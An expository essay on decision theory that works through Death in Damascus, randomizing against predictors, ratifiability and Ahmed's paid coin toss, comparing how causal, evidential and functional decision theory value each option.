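# Randomizing against a predictor that punishes your choice

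## A predictor that punishes whatever you choose

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most textbook problems the world is uncertain, but nobody's forecast of the agent's choice affects the outcome. Whether it rains, for example, doesn't depend on whether anyone expected a walker to bring an umbrella. A smaller family of problems adds a predictor, which forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast. The most famous is Newcomb's problem, where the predictor pays a large sum for one of two options. In a harsher kind of problem, the predictor makes whichever option it foresees the losing one. An agent who chooses in any fixed way then loses every time, so the obvious thing to try is tossing a coin.

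### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 retold an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. Terrified, the man flees to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see the man there because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces the tale through Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* and the title of John O'Hara's novel *Appointment in Samarra* back to versions from the ninth century or earlier.

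Gibbard and Harper made a decision problem out of this by saying how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book and makes it up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in at the stated time, and he knows all of this. (So "I am coming for you" announces an appointment, which can fail. If it guaranteed a meeting, there would be nothing left to decide.) On the scale that Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, takes over from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, survival is worth 10 and death 0:

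| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Neither row is better than the other in both columns, and riding to Aleppo does not change the entry in the book. If the man knew the entry, he would go to the other city. He doesn't know it, but his own decision is excellent evidence about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, deciding on either city gives him evidence that he would be better off in the other.

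Arbital's *Death in Damascus* gives numbers for the first step of this reasoning. Suppose the man thought, before he met Death, that he had a 0.01% chance of suddenly travelling to Aleppo. After the warning he concludes that Damascus is 99.99% likely to be the fatal city, so he flees, expecting to survive with probability 99.99%. If the predictor is perfect, his actual chance of surviving is zero. He might notice himself saddling the camel, realise that Death foresaw this too, and unpack. But once he plans to stay, Aleppo looks safe again. If he can choose only between the two cities, and will act only on a conclusion that still looks right once he has reached it, he never settles on either.

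### Why every fixed procedure loses

The man's predicament is not due to bad reasoning, since there is a general argument that no deterministic procedure can do better. The argument uses diagonalization, which means building a problem out of a given decision procedure so that whatever the procedure outputs is the losing choice.

1. Take any deterministic procedure for choosing a city. It may be a habit, a rule of thumb or a very long computer program. All that matters is that it returns "Damascus" or "Aleppo", and returns the same answer whenever anyone runs it on the same input.
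2. Let the predictor run the procedure in advance, on exactly the situation the man will face.
3. Let Death write the resulting city in the book.
4. The man now runs the procedure himself. He gets the same answer, travels to the city in the book, and scores 0.
5. In the other city he would have scored 10.

This holds whatever the procedure contains. If the procedure is "Work out where Death expects me and go to the other place," the predictor runs that. A procedure that includes a full understanding of the diagonal argument is a longer program, but the predictor can run it too.

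The argument holds only under certain conditions, however. The predictor needs the whole procedure, all of its inputs, and enough time to run it to the end, and the procedure has to stop. The man must also be unable to read the book. If he could, he could follow the rule "go to the city that is not written here", and Death would have no correct entry to make. Finally, Death must base the entry on the man's procedure. An entry fixed without regard to the man would defeat only some ways of choosing. For example, if the book always said Aleppo, someone who never leaves Damascus would live.

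*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) reduces the same idea to a problem for a computer program, called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, picks the safe option, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a deterministic agent knows every logical consequence of the set-up and always takes the better option. It knows what it will pick, so it knows what each option pays. But whichever option it picks is the worse one, which contradicts the assumption that it takes the better one, so no such agent exists. A program that doesn't meet both conditions can still take the safe ½. The man in Damascus has no safe option, so his case is starker.

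### What a coin changes

Staying and going are pure choices: the agent picks one action with certainty. A mixed strategy is a way of picking among actions by chance, with set probabilities, which are the agent's odds. Suppose the man tosses a fair coin, staying on heads and riding on tails, and suppose Death cannot foresee how it lands. Write *q* for the probability that the book says Damascus. The man's expected payoff is

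½ × 10(1 − *q*) + ½ × 10*q* = 5.

The *q* cancels, so the man survives half the time, however well Death knows him and whichever city Death goes to. The diagonal argument fails at its second step, because running the procedure in advance now yields "toss the coin", while the book has to name a city. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) models a version in which Death may also toss a coin, and the man should still toss his.

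This guarantee holds only on average. The man dies on half the tosses, and each time he would have got 10 in the other city, as before.

Game theorists call this structure matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a penny at the same time. One player takes both coins if the sides match, and the other takes both if they differ. Death is the player who wants a match. If winning a penny counts as 10 and losing one as 0, breaking even corresponds to the man's 5.

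*Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) works out what happens to a player who shows tails with frequency *p*. If *p* is below ½, an opponent who knows this can win an average of 1 − 2*p* pennies a round by always showing the appropriate side. If *p* is above ½, the opponent can win 2*p* − 1. Only a frequency of ½ removes this advantage, and the individual tosses must also be unpredictable. A player who alternates between heads and tails has a frequency of exactly ½ but loses every round to anyone who spots the pattern.

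When both players flip fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Similarly, decision theorists call the man's coin flip ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to him once he is sure he has settled on it. I would not rely too heavily on the analogy, however.

 

The rules of matching pennies keep each player's coin hidden from the other, but Death in Damascus has no such rule, so we have to add that secrecy as an assumption about Death.

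### What the three theories evaluate

Decision theorists disagree about how to value the man's options, and three theories come up repeatedly in the debate. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) distinguish them by the question an agent following each theory asks.

- Causal decision theory (CDT): which act would have the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence?
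- Evidential decision theory (EDT): which act would be the best news about the outcome?
- Functional decision theory (FDT): which output of my decision procedure would be best, given that the same output appears wherever the procedure runs, including inside a predictor?

EDT, CDT and FDT each take a weighted average of the payoffs in the possible states of the world, but they use different weights. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives the formulas. For an act *a* and a state *s*, EDT uses the conditional probability P(*s* | *a*). CDT uses P(*s* | do(*a*)), the probability of *s* if an intervention set the act to *a* without changing anything that does not causally depend on the act. FDT applies the same "do" operation to the output of the decision procedure, so the prediction changes with the act.

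Suppose Death predicts pure choices perfectly but cannot foresee the coin. For a follower of EDT, staying and going are each worth 0, because choosing either city is conclusive evidence that Death is waiting there, and the coin is worth 5. A follower of FDT gets the same values by reasoning that if the procedure returned "Aleppo", the predictor's copy would have returned "Aleppo" too. A follower of CDT treats the entry in the book as settled, so staying is worth 10(1 − *q*) and going is worth 10*q*, where *q* is his probability that the book names the city he is in. At *q* = ½, staying, going and the coin are all worth 5 to him, even though a man who simply picks a city is certain to die.

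### Four things a predictor may know

So far we have assumed that Death can foresee the man's decisions but not how his coin will land. Other assumptions are possible, and the coin's value depends heavily on which one applies. Without a coin, the man gets 0 in every row below.

| What the predictor knows | Expected payoff from a fair coin |
|---|---|
| The outcome of any deterministic procedure | 5 |
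| The agent's odds as well | 5 |
| How the coin will land | 0 |
| That the agent is using a coin, which it then punishes | 0 |

A predictor that can only run deterministic procedures has to guess the outcome when the man decides by flipping a coin. Even a biased coin might help him if Death guesses wrong about the bias.

An odds-reading predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not how the coin will land. If the man stays with probability *p*, Death goes to the city he is more likely to choose, and the man's expected payoff is 10 times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. That is 3 for a 70–30 coin and still 5 for a fair one. The post *[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus* describes a milder version, in which Death picks a city at random with the same odds as the man. Its author later withdrew the post's analysis of CDT but not this definition. The expected payoff in this version is 20*p*(1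 − *p*), which is 4.2 for the 70–30 coin and again 5 for the fair one.

Such a Death could naturally work by simulation. The predictor runs a copy of the man once, lets the copy toss its own coin, and places Death in whichever city the copy picks. The man's chance of escape then depends on whether the two coins are independent. If the copy's coin always lands the same way as his, Death will always be in the city he chooses. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes the same distinction in a related problem about boxes of money, where randomizing between the boxes is the best policy to adopt in advance if the agent and its simulation can randomize independently.

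That last Death is a coin-reading predictor, which also knows how the coin will land. The coin is useless against it, since "toss this coin, which will come up tails" is just another deterministic procedure. Soares and Levinstein consider an agent who decides with a mental coin that looks random to her but not to Death, and she dies whichever way it lands. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives an example of such a coin, which is whether the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know the answer until you do the sum, but a predictor that can simulate your thoughts in detail might. Neal adds that a detailed simulation would have to include the agent's surroundings, perhaps even the coins being flipped.

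According to Oesterheld and colleagues, an adversary trying to predict a computer program would need its source code, the exact state of the machine, and the exact content of any random input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. They conclude that artificial agents can almost always randomize independently in practice. A predictor that can read the coin is therefore a strong assumption, though a coherent one.

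A predictor may also be able to foresee one source of chance but not another. The blog post *Dicing with death* describes a man who deliberates until he is perfectly undecided, so that something in his head has to break the tie. If Death can foresee neither the tie-break nor a coin flip, indecision alone is worth 5, so the man hardly needs a coin. If Death can foresee only the tie-break, indecision is worth 0 and the coin is worth 5.

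The table's last row differs in kind from the others because it requires Death to act on the knowledge that the man will use a coin. That knowledge alone doesn't help Death. In Ahmed's version of the story, as Lu retells it, a merchant offers to sell the man a coin toss. Death has foreseen whether the man will accept but not how the coin will land, so the coin is still worth 5, less the merchant's fee. Armendt takes a case in which Death does act on the knowledge from a 1985 paper by Paul Weirich. If the man randomizes, Death will know, abandon the appointment book, and find him wherever he is, so the coin is useless even if Death can't predict how it will land.

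Against the same odds-reading Death, a man who picks a city gets 0 and a man who tosses a fair coin gets 5. They differ only in method, so the table doesn't settle the matter against the coin. The 5 may still seem due to a gap in Death's knowledge, because the same man tosses the same coin in every row of the table and gets 5 or 0 depending only on Death.

Armendt warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it, but he also says that a problem which forbids or penalizes mixed strategies imposes an outside constraint on the agent. Lu asks what could explain why Death can foresee everything a man will decide but not how a coin will land. If the coin saves the man, that may be because he has found the right way to choose, or because whoever wrote the problem made Death unable to predict the coin.

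## Work out the odds and check that they are stable

In Gibbard and Harper's story the two cities are equally bad, so a man who has decided to toss a coin uses a fair one. If one city is worse, he has to choose the odds, and the best odds depend on what the predictor does after reading them. A follower of CDT also has to check whether the odds would still look best to him once he had settled on them.

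### Odds for two unequal cities

Suppose that meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad, so that the man gets 5 there even if Death expects him.

| | Death expects Damascus | Death expects Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 5 |

If Death foresees pure choices, a man who always stays gets 0 and a man who always goes gets 5. So a coin has to beat 5. Let *p* be the probability that the man goes to Aleppo and *q* the probability that Death expects him there. Death cannot foresee the coin, so for any given odds the man's destination and Death's entry are independent. The man's expected payoff is

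10(1 − *p*)*q* + 10*p*(1 − *q*) + 5*pq* = 10*p* + 10*q* − 15*pq*.

The value of *q* depends on how the predictor makes its forecast. If it draws the forecast from the man's own odds, as a Death that simulates him would, then *q* = *p* and his payoff is 20*p* − 15*p*². The slope of this curve, 20 − 30*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the payoff peaks at 6.67.

A hostile predictor reads the odds and then makes whichever prediction hurts the man more. The man gets 10*p* if Death expects Damascus and 10 − 5*p* if Death expects Aleppo. He can count only on the smaller of these, which is largest when the two are equal and it makes no difference to him where Death waits. This again happens at *p* = 2/3, with a payoff of 6.67. Game theorists call this maximin reasoning, which means choosing the odds with the best worst case.

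A predictor that forecasts the likelier city is easier to exploit, because it aims for accuracy rather than harm. If *p* is below ½, Death waits in Damascus and the man gets 10*p*, which is less than 5. If *p* is above ½, Death waits in Aleppo and the man gets 10 − 5*p*. That is 7.45 at 51% and 7.495 at 50.1%, so he can get as close to 7.5 as he likes by lowering *p* towards ½. At exactly ½ the cities are equally likely, and he gets less than 7.5 unless Death always breaks ties by waiting in Aleppo. Without that tie-breaking rule, no odds give him the full 7.5.

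The trick is risky if the man has misjudged his predictor. If he uses 51%, a hostile Death would wait in Damascus and limit him to 5.1. Odds of 2/3 give him 6.67 against all of these predictors.

### Odds that survive being chosen

These calculations let the forecast vary with the odds. A follower of CDT holds the forecast fixed when he decides, but his decision is still evidence about it. Ratifiability is a test of whether the decision survives that evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea informally in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise version. An option *A* is ratifiable if and only if

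U(*A* | *A*) ≥ U(*B* | *A*) for every alternative *B*.

Here U(*B* | *A*) is the expected payoff of *B* under CDT, given the beliefs of someone who is sure they have settled on *A*. So the man supposes that he has settled on *A*, works out where Death probably is, and uses that one estimate to compare all his options.

Against a predictor that draws its forecast from his odds, the comparison comes out like this:

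| What the man has settled on | Damascus is worth | Aleppo is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Damascus for certain | 0 | 10 |
| A fair coin | 5 | 7.5 |
| Aleppo with probability 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Aleppo for certain | 10 | 5 |

Neither pure choice is stable. A man sure he will choose Damascus would rather be in Aleppo, and a man sure he will choose Aleppo would gain 5 by staying in Damascus. A fair coin is also unstable, since it is worth 6.25 and Aleppo is worth 7.5. If he chooses Aleppo with probability 2/3, both cities and every mixture of them are worth the same, so he can't gain by changing his odds.

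Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, uses this test to argue for mixed strategies. Harper's rule is to consider only ratifiable options and choose the one with the highest expected payoff by CDT's standard. The rule excludes unratifiable options because committing to one gives you evidence that the commitment is a mistake.

The obvious objection is that the rule rejects both cities. Reed Richter argued that this favours EDT. If staying has a small advantage, such as a chance to visit one's mother, it is clearly the right choice under EDT, while both cities are still unstable under CDT.

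Harper replies that game theory has the same feature. In a game like matching pennies, neither pure choice is stable, and game theorists randomize between the two without concluding that their theory is broken. The man can also randomize if Death responds to the odds he uses, as Harper explicitly assumes.

In Richter's second example, you and a partner each pick one of two options, and you expect your partner to pick the same one as you. You get 10 if you both take the first, get 100 if you differ, and lose 1,000 if you both take the second. A follower of EDT takes the first option and gets 10. Harper calculates that if your partner independently uses the same odds, taking the first option with probability 0.9244 is ratifiable and yields 16.8 on average. The instability of the pure choices was a useful sign in this case, because the mixture earns more than the best pure choice.

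Mixtures also rescue the rule from an embarrassing case that Harper takes from Skyrms. A predictor hides money under three shells:

- If he expects you to pick shell 1, he puts ten cents under it and nothing under the others.
- If he expects shell 2, he puts $10 there and $100 under shell 3.
- If he expects shell 3, he puts $20 there and $200 under shell 2.

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure choice, and it pays ten cents, although either of the other shells would pay at least $10. Picking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and it pays $73.33 on average if the forecast follows the same odds. Harper's rule then selects this mixture. If no pure or mixed choice is ratifiable, Harper is content for CDT to make no recommendation.

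### Deliberation that settles on the odds

So far the man has worked out his odds with algebra. Skyrms showed how he might arrive at them just by thinking about what to do. In this model, the man has a probability for each city that he will end up going there, and he repeats two steps:

1. He works out where Death probably is, given those probabilities, and what each city is therefore worth.
2. He becomes more confident that he will do whatever looks better than his current prospects, and less confident that he will do whatever looks worse.

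His "current prospects" are the average worth of the two cities, weighted by his probability of going to each. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) gives an example rule for the second step, which is to multiply each act's probability by its expected payoff and divide by the current prospects.

To apply this to the unequal cities, we can start with the man completely undecided. At *p* = ½, Aleppo is worth 7.5 and Damascus 5, so his prospects are 6.25, and his probability of going to Aleppo rises to ½ × 7.5 / 6.25 = 0.6. Death is now more likely to be in Aleppo, so Aleppo's value falls to 7 and Damascus's rises to 6. Aleppo is still worth more, so the probability rises again, but only to 0.636. The next values are 0.652 and 0.660, and they approach 2/3, where the cities are equally good and the probability stops changing.

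The updating can also be continuous. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses an equation in which the probability of an act changes at a rate proportional to its advantage over the other act. Khan puts the resting point at a 0.474 chance of fleeing when survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1, but these payoffs give about 0.45, the point at which 10*q* = 9 − 10*q*. Armendt notes that continuous deliberation always settles in Death in Damascus. Deliberation in separate steps may swing back and forth unless the steps get smaller over time.

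The same odds appear in Skyrms's work as a limit on what an agent can know about herself. In his "Mean Demon" problem, the agent loses 50 for one act if the demon foresaw it, 100 for the other if the demon foresaw it, and nothing for an unforeseen act. These are the payoffs of our two cities on a different scale. Suppose the agent can't randomize, knows that she will maximize her expected payoff, and knows how she would break a tie. Then her beliefs can't be consistent, because whichever act she expected to perform, the other would look better. If she doesn't know how she would break a tie, her only consistent belief is that there is a 2/3 chance the demon foresaw the act with the smaller loss.

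Harper argues that a man who stops deliberating at such a point has turned himself into a chance device. If he then has to act, or acts on a whim, he carries out the mixed strategy without needing a coin. The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* goes further and treats a state of indecision as an option in its own right. Cases like this one then have a ratifiable option, which the man can choose directly, without the gradual process. The post also questions that process, since it's not obvious why discovering that an act looks better should make a rational person only slightly more confident of doing it.

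### What the man may do at the balance point

Joyce thinks CDT already requires the man to deliberate until he reaches the balance point. He argues from a principle he calls Full Information, under which you should act on your estimates only if they include all the freely available evidence about what your acts are likely to cause. A blackjack player who is free to look at her face-down card would be foolish to bet without looking. Similarly, the man's own leanings are freely available evidence about Death's entry, so he should keep taking them into account until doing so no longer changes his estimates.

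Joyce was answering Murder Lesion, Andy Egan's supposed counterexample to CDT. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and holding fire 0. A brain lesion, which 20% of people have, makes people much more likely to shoot and certain to miss. At a 20% chance of having the lesion, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so Egan took CDT to recommend it, although most people who shoot will miss. Joyce replies that wanting to shoot is evidence of having the lesion. Deliberation settles only when you think the chance is 25%, which makes shooting and holding fire both worth 0.

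At that point, according to Joyce, you may shoot, hold fire, or toss a coin with any bias you like. You know you will regret either pure choice once you have made it, but you don't yet know whether the regret will be justified. Your expected payoffs already include each possible regret, weighted by how likely you are to make the choice that brings it, so giving the ratifiable mixture extra credit would count those regrets twice.

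Frank Arntzenius, whose view Armendt and Joyce both discuss, is stricter. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, and must therefore be at the balance point when deciding. He treats a mixed decision as a state of belief, so choosing Aleppo with probability 2/3 means acting while 2/3 confident of going there. Armendt is less strict than Arntzenius or Joyce. Deliberation takes time, so someone who has to leave at dawn can reasonably act on whatever he believes then. Armendt also says that someone can "just pick" if he sees that his deliberation is heading for a tie.

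Telling the man in Damascus to "just pick" a city could be bad advice. Both cities are worth 6.67 at the balance point by CDT's standard, but if Death can foresee how the man breaks the tie, the man will get 5 in Aleppo or 0 in Damascus.

### Is choosing a coin evidence about the forecast?

The odds of 2/3 passed the test because a man who settled on them would think it 2/3 likely that Death's entry names Aleppo. In other problems, settling on a coin may leave the agent's beliefs about the world unchanged. Joyce (2009) shows that no coin is then ratifiable unless the options were already tied (*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*).

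His example is a version of Murder Lesion in which you initially have a 30% chance of having the lesion and a miss loses you only 10. Shooting is initially worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Deciding to shoot raises the chance of the lesion to 75% and makes shooting worth −5, so it isn't ratifiable. Suppose you instead toss a coin and shoot with probability *p*. The toss isn't evidence about the lesion, so you still think the chance of having it is 30%. Shooting is still worth 4, while the coin is worth only 4*p*. You would rather shoot than toss the coin, whatever its bias, so tossing it isn't ratifiable either.

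Whether this affects the man in Damascus depends on what Death responds to. Unlike a lesion, an odds-reading predictor responds to the odds he settles on, so those odds are evidence about its forecast. Joyce's objection would apply if Death judged the man only by his temperament and ignored coins. The man might then think the entry equally likely to name either city even after choosing a coin. If so, Aleppo would be worth 7.5 to him, and every coin would be worth less. Skyrms says in a note that free access to random strategies, uncorrelated with the state of the world, would give the Mean Demon's victim a ratifiable option. By Joyce's arithmetic, that is true only if her beliefs already make the two acts equally good.

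Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, raises a different worry, that the natural way to value a mixture, averaging the values of the things it mixes, can go badly wrong. Suppose an animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be cats or dogs. An even-money bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. A friend proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. This mixes two fair bets, but you are certain to lose because the brothers are the same species.

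Plommer thinks Arntzenius makes the same mistake. Suppose the man's "mixed decision" is only a state of indecision, and Death can foresee how it will end. Averaging the two cities at the balance point gives 6.67, but the man goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time and gets 5, and gets 0 the rest of the time, for an average of 3.33. He would do better simply to go to Aleppo. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account, which doesn't rely on mixed decisions to explain why the man may act.

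### Stable odds and best odds

For the two unequal cities, the ratifiable odds were also the best advance policy against a predictor that draws its forecast from them. That was a coincidence of the payoffs. Suppose instead that survival is worth $1,000,000 and that fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, whether or not the man survives. Let *p* now be the probability that he flees and *q* the probability that Death expects him to. His expected payoff in dollars is

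V(*p*, *q*) = 1,000,000[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*] − 1,000*p*.

To find the ratifiable odds, hold the forecast fixed and see how the payoff changes with *p*:

∂V/∂*p* = 1,000,000(1 − 2*q*) − 1,000 = 999,000 − 2,000,000*q*.

This is zero when *q* = 0.4995. The predictor draws its forecast from the man's odds, so *p* equals *q*, and the ratifiable chance of fleeing is 49.95%.

To find the best advance policy, let the forecast move with the odds by setting *q* = *p* at the start:

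V(*p*, *p*) = 1,999,000*p* − 2,000,000*p*².

The slope is now 1,999,000 − 4,000,000*p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.49975. The best chance of fleeing is 49.975%.

The post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* derives both results for stakes a thousand times smaller. It corrects *[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus*, which attributed the second result to Joyce's version of CDT. The mistake was to set the forecast equal to the odds before differentiating instead of afterwards. This changes the question from what is best given the forecast to what it would be best to be forecast as doing.

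The corrected post also objects that Joyce's method ignores whether Death can read the coin. Against a coin-reading Death, the man dies wherever he goes, so fleeing only wastes money and he should flee with probability zero. Yet the method still gives a 49.95% chance of fleeing, because it treats the man's destination and Death's entry as independent in both cases. The post argues that this is hard to reconcile with Full Information, since the man knows which kind of Death he faces. A defender of CDT can reply that neither staying nor going would change the entry, so the extra knowledge isn't about what his acts would cause. The arithmetic can't settle this disagreement, which also arises in Newcomb's problem.

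Against a hostile Death, the man should flee exactly half the time. Travel lowers his payoff by the same amount wherever Death waits, so at these odds his payoff doesn't depend on the forecast. The best policy against the forecast-drawing Death, 49.975%, is halfway between this maximin figure and the ratifiable 49.95%. This is because the slope of V(*p*, *p*) is the sum of the effects of changing the act and changing the forecast. The first effect is zero at the ratifiable odds and the second is zero at the maximin odds. Both fall at the same rate as *p* rises, so their sum is zero at the midpoint. All these odds coincide if the two ways of escaping are worth the same, as they did when each was worth 10.

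Harper overlooks this distinction in one place. In his version, death is worth −100, escape is worth 0, and staying earns an extra 5 for visiting one's mother. He says that deliberation still settles at a 50% chance of staying. The maximin odds are 50%, but deliberation settles at 52.5%.

In the million-dollar case, the difference between the policies hardly matters. The ratifiable odds give the man $499,500 on average, and the best odds give him 12.5 cents more. But the gap can be enormous. *Back to ratificationism?* describes a predictor who fills two boxes, one black and one white, of which you may open one. If she expects you to open the black box, she puts $1,000,000 in the white one and $2 in the black one. If she expects you to open the white box, she puts $1,000 in the black one and $1 in the white one. The following figures assume that she draws her forecast from your odds:

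| Policy | Chance of opening black | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Always white | 0% | $1 |
| Always black | 100% | $2 |
| Ratifiable odds | 0.1% | $999 |
| Best advance policy | 50% | $250,251 |

The ratifiable odds are so lopsided because they must make the two boxes equally attractive. The white box might contain a million dollars, so it looks only as good as the black one if you think the million is very unlikely to be there. You will think that only if you are almost certain to open the white box. A fair coin would give you a one-in-four chance of the million. I think this case is much more damaging to ratifiability, as a guide to choosing odds, than the 12.5 cents.

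### Why obey the coin once it has landed?

In the example of the two unequal cities, the man has tossed his two-thirds coin and it has come up "Aleppo", but he hasn't left yet. The result is no evidence about Death's entry, so both cities are still worth 6.67 to him. By CDT's standard, he therefore has no reason either to follow the coin or to ignore it. Joyce uses this to argue that the man has no special reason to act on the ratifiable mixture. Following the coin may still be a convenient way to end his indecision.

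His indifference could still hurt him. If he would go to Aleppo however the coin lands, his real chance of going there is 100%, and a Death who forecasts his behaviour will limit him to 5. Joyce points out in his 2009 talk that people can often go back on a coin toss, and that the probabilities in the problem may have to allow for this. The man's protection depends on the odds of where he actually goes, after any second thoughts.

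At any other odds he has a reason to ignore the coin. Suppose he adopts the best advance policy in the million-dollar case, and the coin comes up "flee". Given the forecast, staying is worth $499,750 and fleeing $499,250, so he expects to gain $500 by staying. The temptation is far greater with the two boxes. If you toss a fair coin and it comes up "black", the black box is worth $501 and the white one $500,000.50. But if you are someone who would switch, the predictor will have expected you to open the white box, and you will find $1 in it.

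The predictor that forecasts the more likely city creates the same difficulty. To get 7.45, the man must go to Aleppo 51% of the time, knowing that Death is waiting there and that Damascus is safe. No odds other than ½ are ratifiable against this predictor, and a fair coin is ratifiable only if Death breaks ties by choosing Aleppo exactly two-thirds of the time.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses the principle that if a plan maximizes expected utility, each act in it should still do so when the time comes to perform it. Suppose we rank plans by their payoff after accounting for the predictor's response, and judge individual acts by CDT. Then the best plan for the two boxes is to toss a fair coin and open the box it selects, but opening the black box when the coin selects it is a bad act.

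The man could solve this by giving up the ability to renege, for example by handing the decision to a machine that takes him wherever the coin says. If he sets the machine before Death makes up the appointment book, his setting influences the forecast, so a follower of CDT will choose the best odds. If the book is already complete, he would rather set the machine to keep him in Damascus, for the same reason that he would rather ignore the coin.

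A follower of FDT, the theory Soares and Levinstein defend, doesn't need a machine. When the coin comes up "black", she asks what her decision procedure should output in that situation, given that the predictor's copy of her will give the same output. She opens the black box because she can expect $501 if the output is "obey", but gets only $1 if it is "switch", since the predictor then always expects white.

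## Decide whether an unpredictable coin is worth its price

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) puts a price on the coin, which the man in Damascus has so far had for free. A merchant offers him a toss of a fair coin for a small fee. On heads he will ride to Aleppo, and on tails he will stay. Death has foreseen whether he will accept, but not how the coin will land. If the man declines and picks a city himself, Death has foreseen that choice too.

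Many people feel sure that he should pay. Ahmed shows that a follower of CDT won't, and concludes that CDT is false.

### Why a follower of CDT refuses

Survival is again worth 10 and death 0, and *f* is the fee. Lu reproduces Ahmed's table of payoffs:

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
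| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay and toss | −*f* | 10 − *f* | 10 − *f* | −*f* |

The coin can never come out on top:

1. Let *q* be the man's probability that Death is in Damascus. By CDT's standard, Aleppo is worth 10*q* and Damascus 10(1 − *q*).
2. These add up to 10 whatever *q* is, so at least one city is worth 5 or more.
3. The coin lands independently of where Death is. It gives the man an even chance of survival at any *q*, so it is worth 5 − *f*.
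4. The better city therefore beats the coin by at least *f*.

Further deliberation doesn't make the coin a better choice, because it only changes *q*. At *q* = ½, the man would lose exactly the fee by tossing. At *q* = 0.9, Aleppo is worth 9, and the coin looks even worse. The coin isn't ratifiable either, because a man who was sure he would buy it would still think that one of the cities was worth at least 5.

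A follower of EDT still values each city at 0, since Death will be waiting there. The coin is worth 5 − *f*, so he buys it at any fee *f* below 5, half the value of his life. He would pay less if Death were fallible. If Death foresees pure choices with probability *r*, each city is worth 10(1 − *r*) and he would pay at most 10*r* − 5. That is 4.9 when Death is right 99% of the time, 2.5 at 75%, and 0 at 50%, when Death is only guessing.

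*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* includes a short program that gives EDT's answer when the coin is free. It starts from a population in which a third of merchants always flee, a third always stay and a third toss a coin. Death knows which type he faces. The program calculates each type's average payoff and selects the coin. The paper gives the coin's value as 445.5, though the payoffs it uses average 499.5.

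### What the critics conclude

Soares and Levinstein suppose that life is worth $1,000, travel is free and the coin costs $1. By CDT's standard, buying the coin is worth $499, while one of the cities is always worth at least $500, so a CDT agent refuses the coin. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would really do the same.

They argue that CDT goes wrong by ignoring how Death's entry depends on the man's decision procedure, even though his choice doesn't cause the entry. FDT takes this dependence into account, so a follower of FDT buys the coin.

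EDT gives the same answer, but Soares and Levinstein think it does so for the wrong reason, because EDT counts every correlation, useful or not. They imagine a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter if either the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. A follower of EDT pays, since paying proves that the house is sound. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, so followers of CDT and FDT keep the money.

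Soares and Levinstein also admit that the coin is an objection only to the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius defend, since another version might buy it. To make an objection that applies to every version, they remove the coin and add a third destination, Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth $500 to the man because he can talk to the gods, while surviving there costs him $1. Wherever Death waits, either city pays more than the mountain, so CDT rules out the climb. Yet a man who climbs gets $500, while one who picks a city gets nothing.

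Yudkowsky and Soares set the value of life at $1,000,000 and again offer the coin for $1. Carl, their follower of CDT, declines: "I've decided that I'd rather take my chances with certain death." They call this "wildly irrational". Carl knows that he will die in whichever city he picks and that the coin would give him an even chance of surviving. But instead of using those beliefs to choose, he imagines each act with Death's entry held fixed, and by that calculation one of the cities already gives him at least an even chance.

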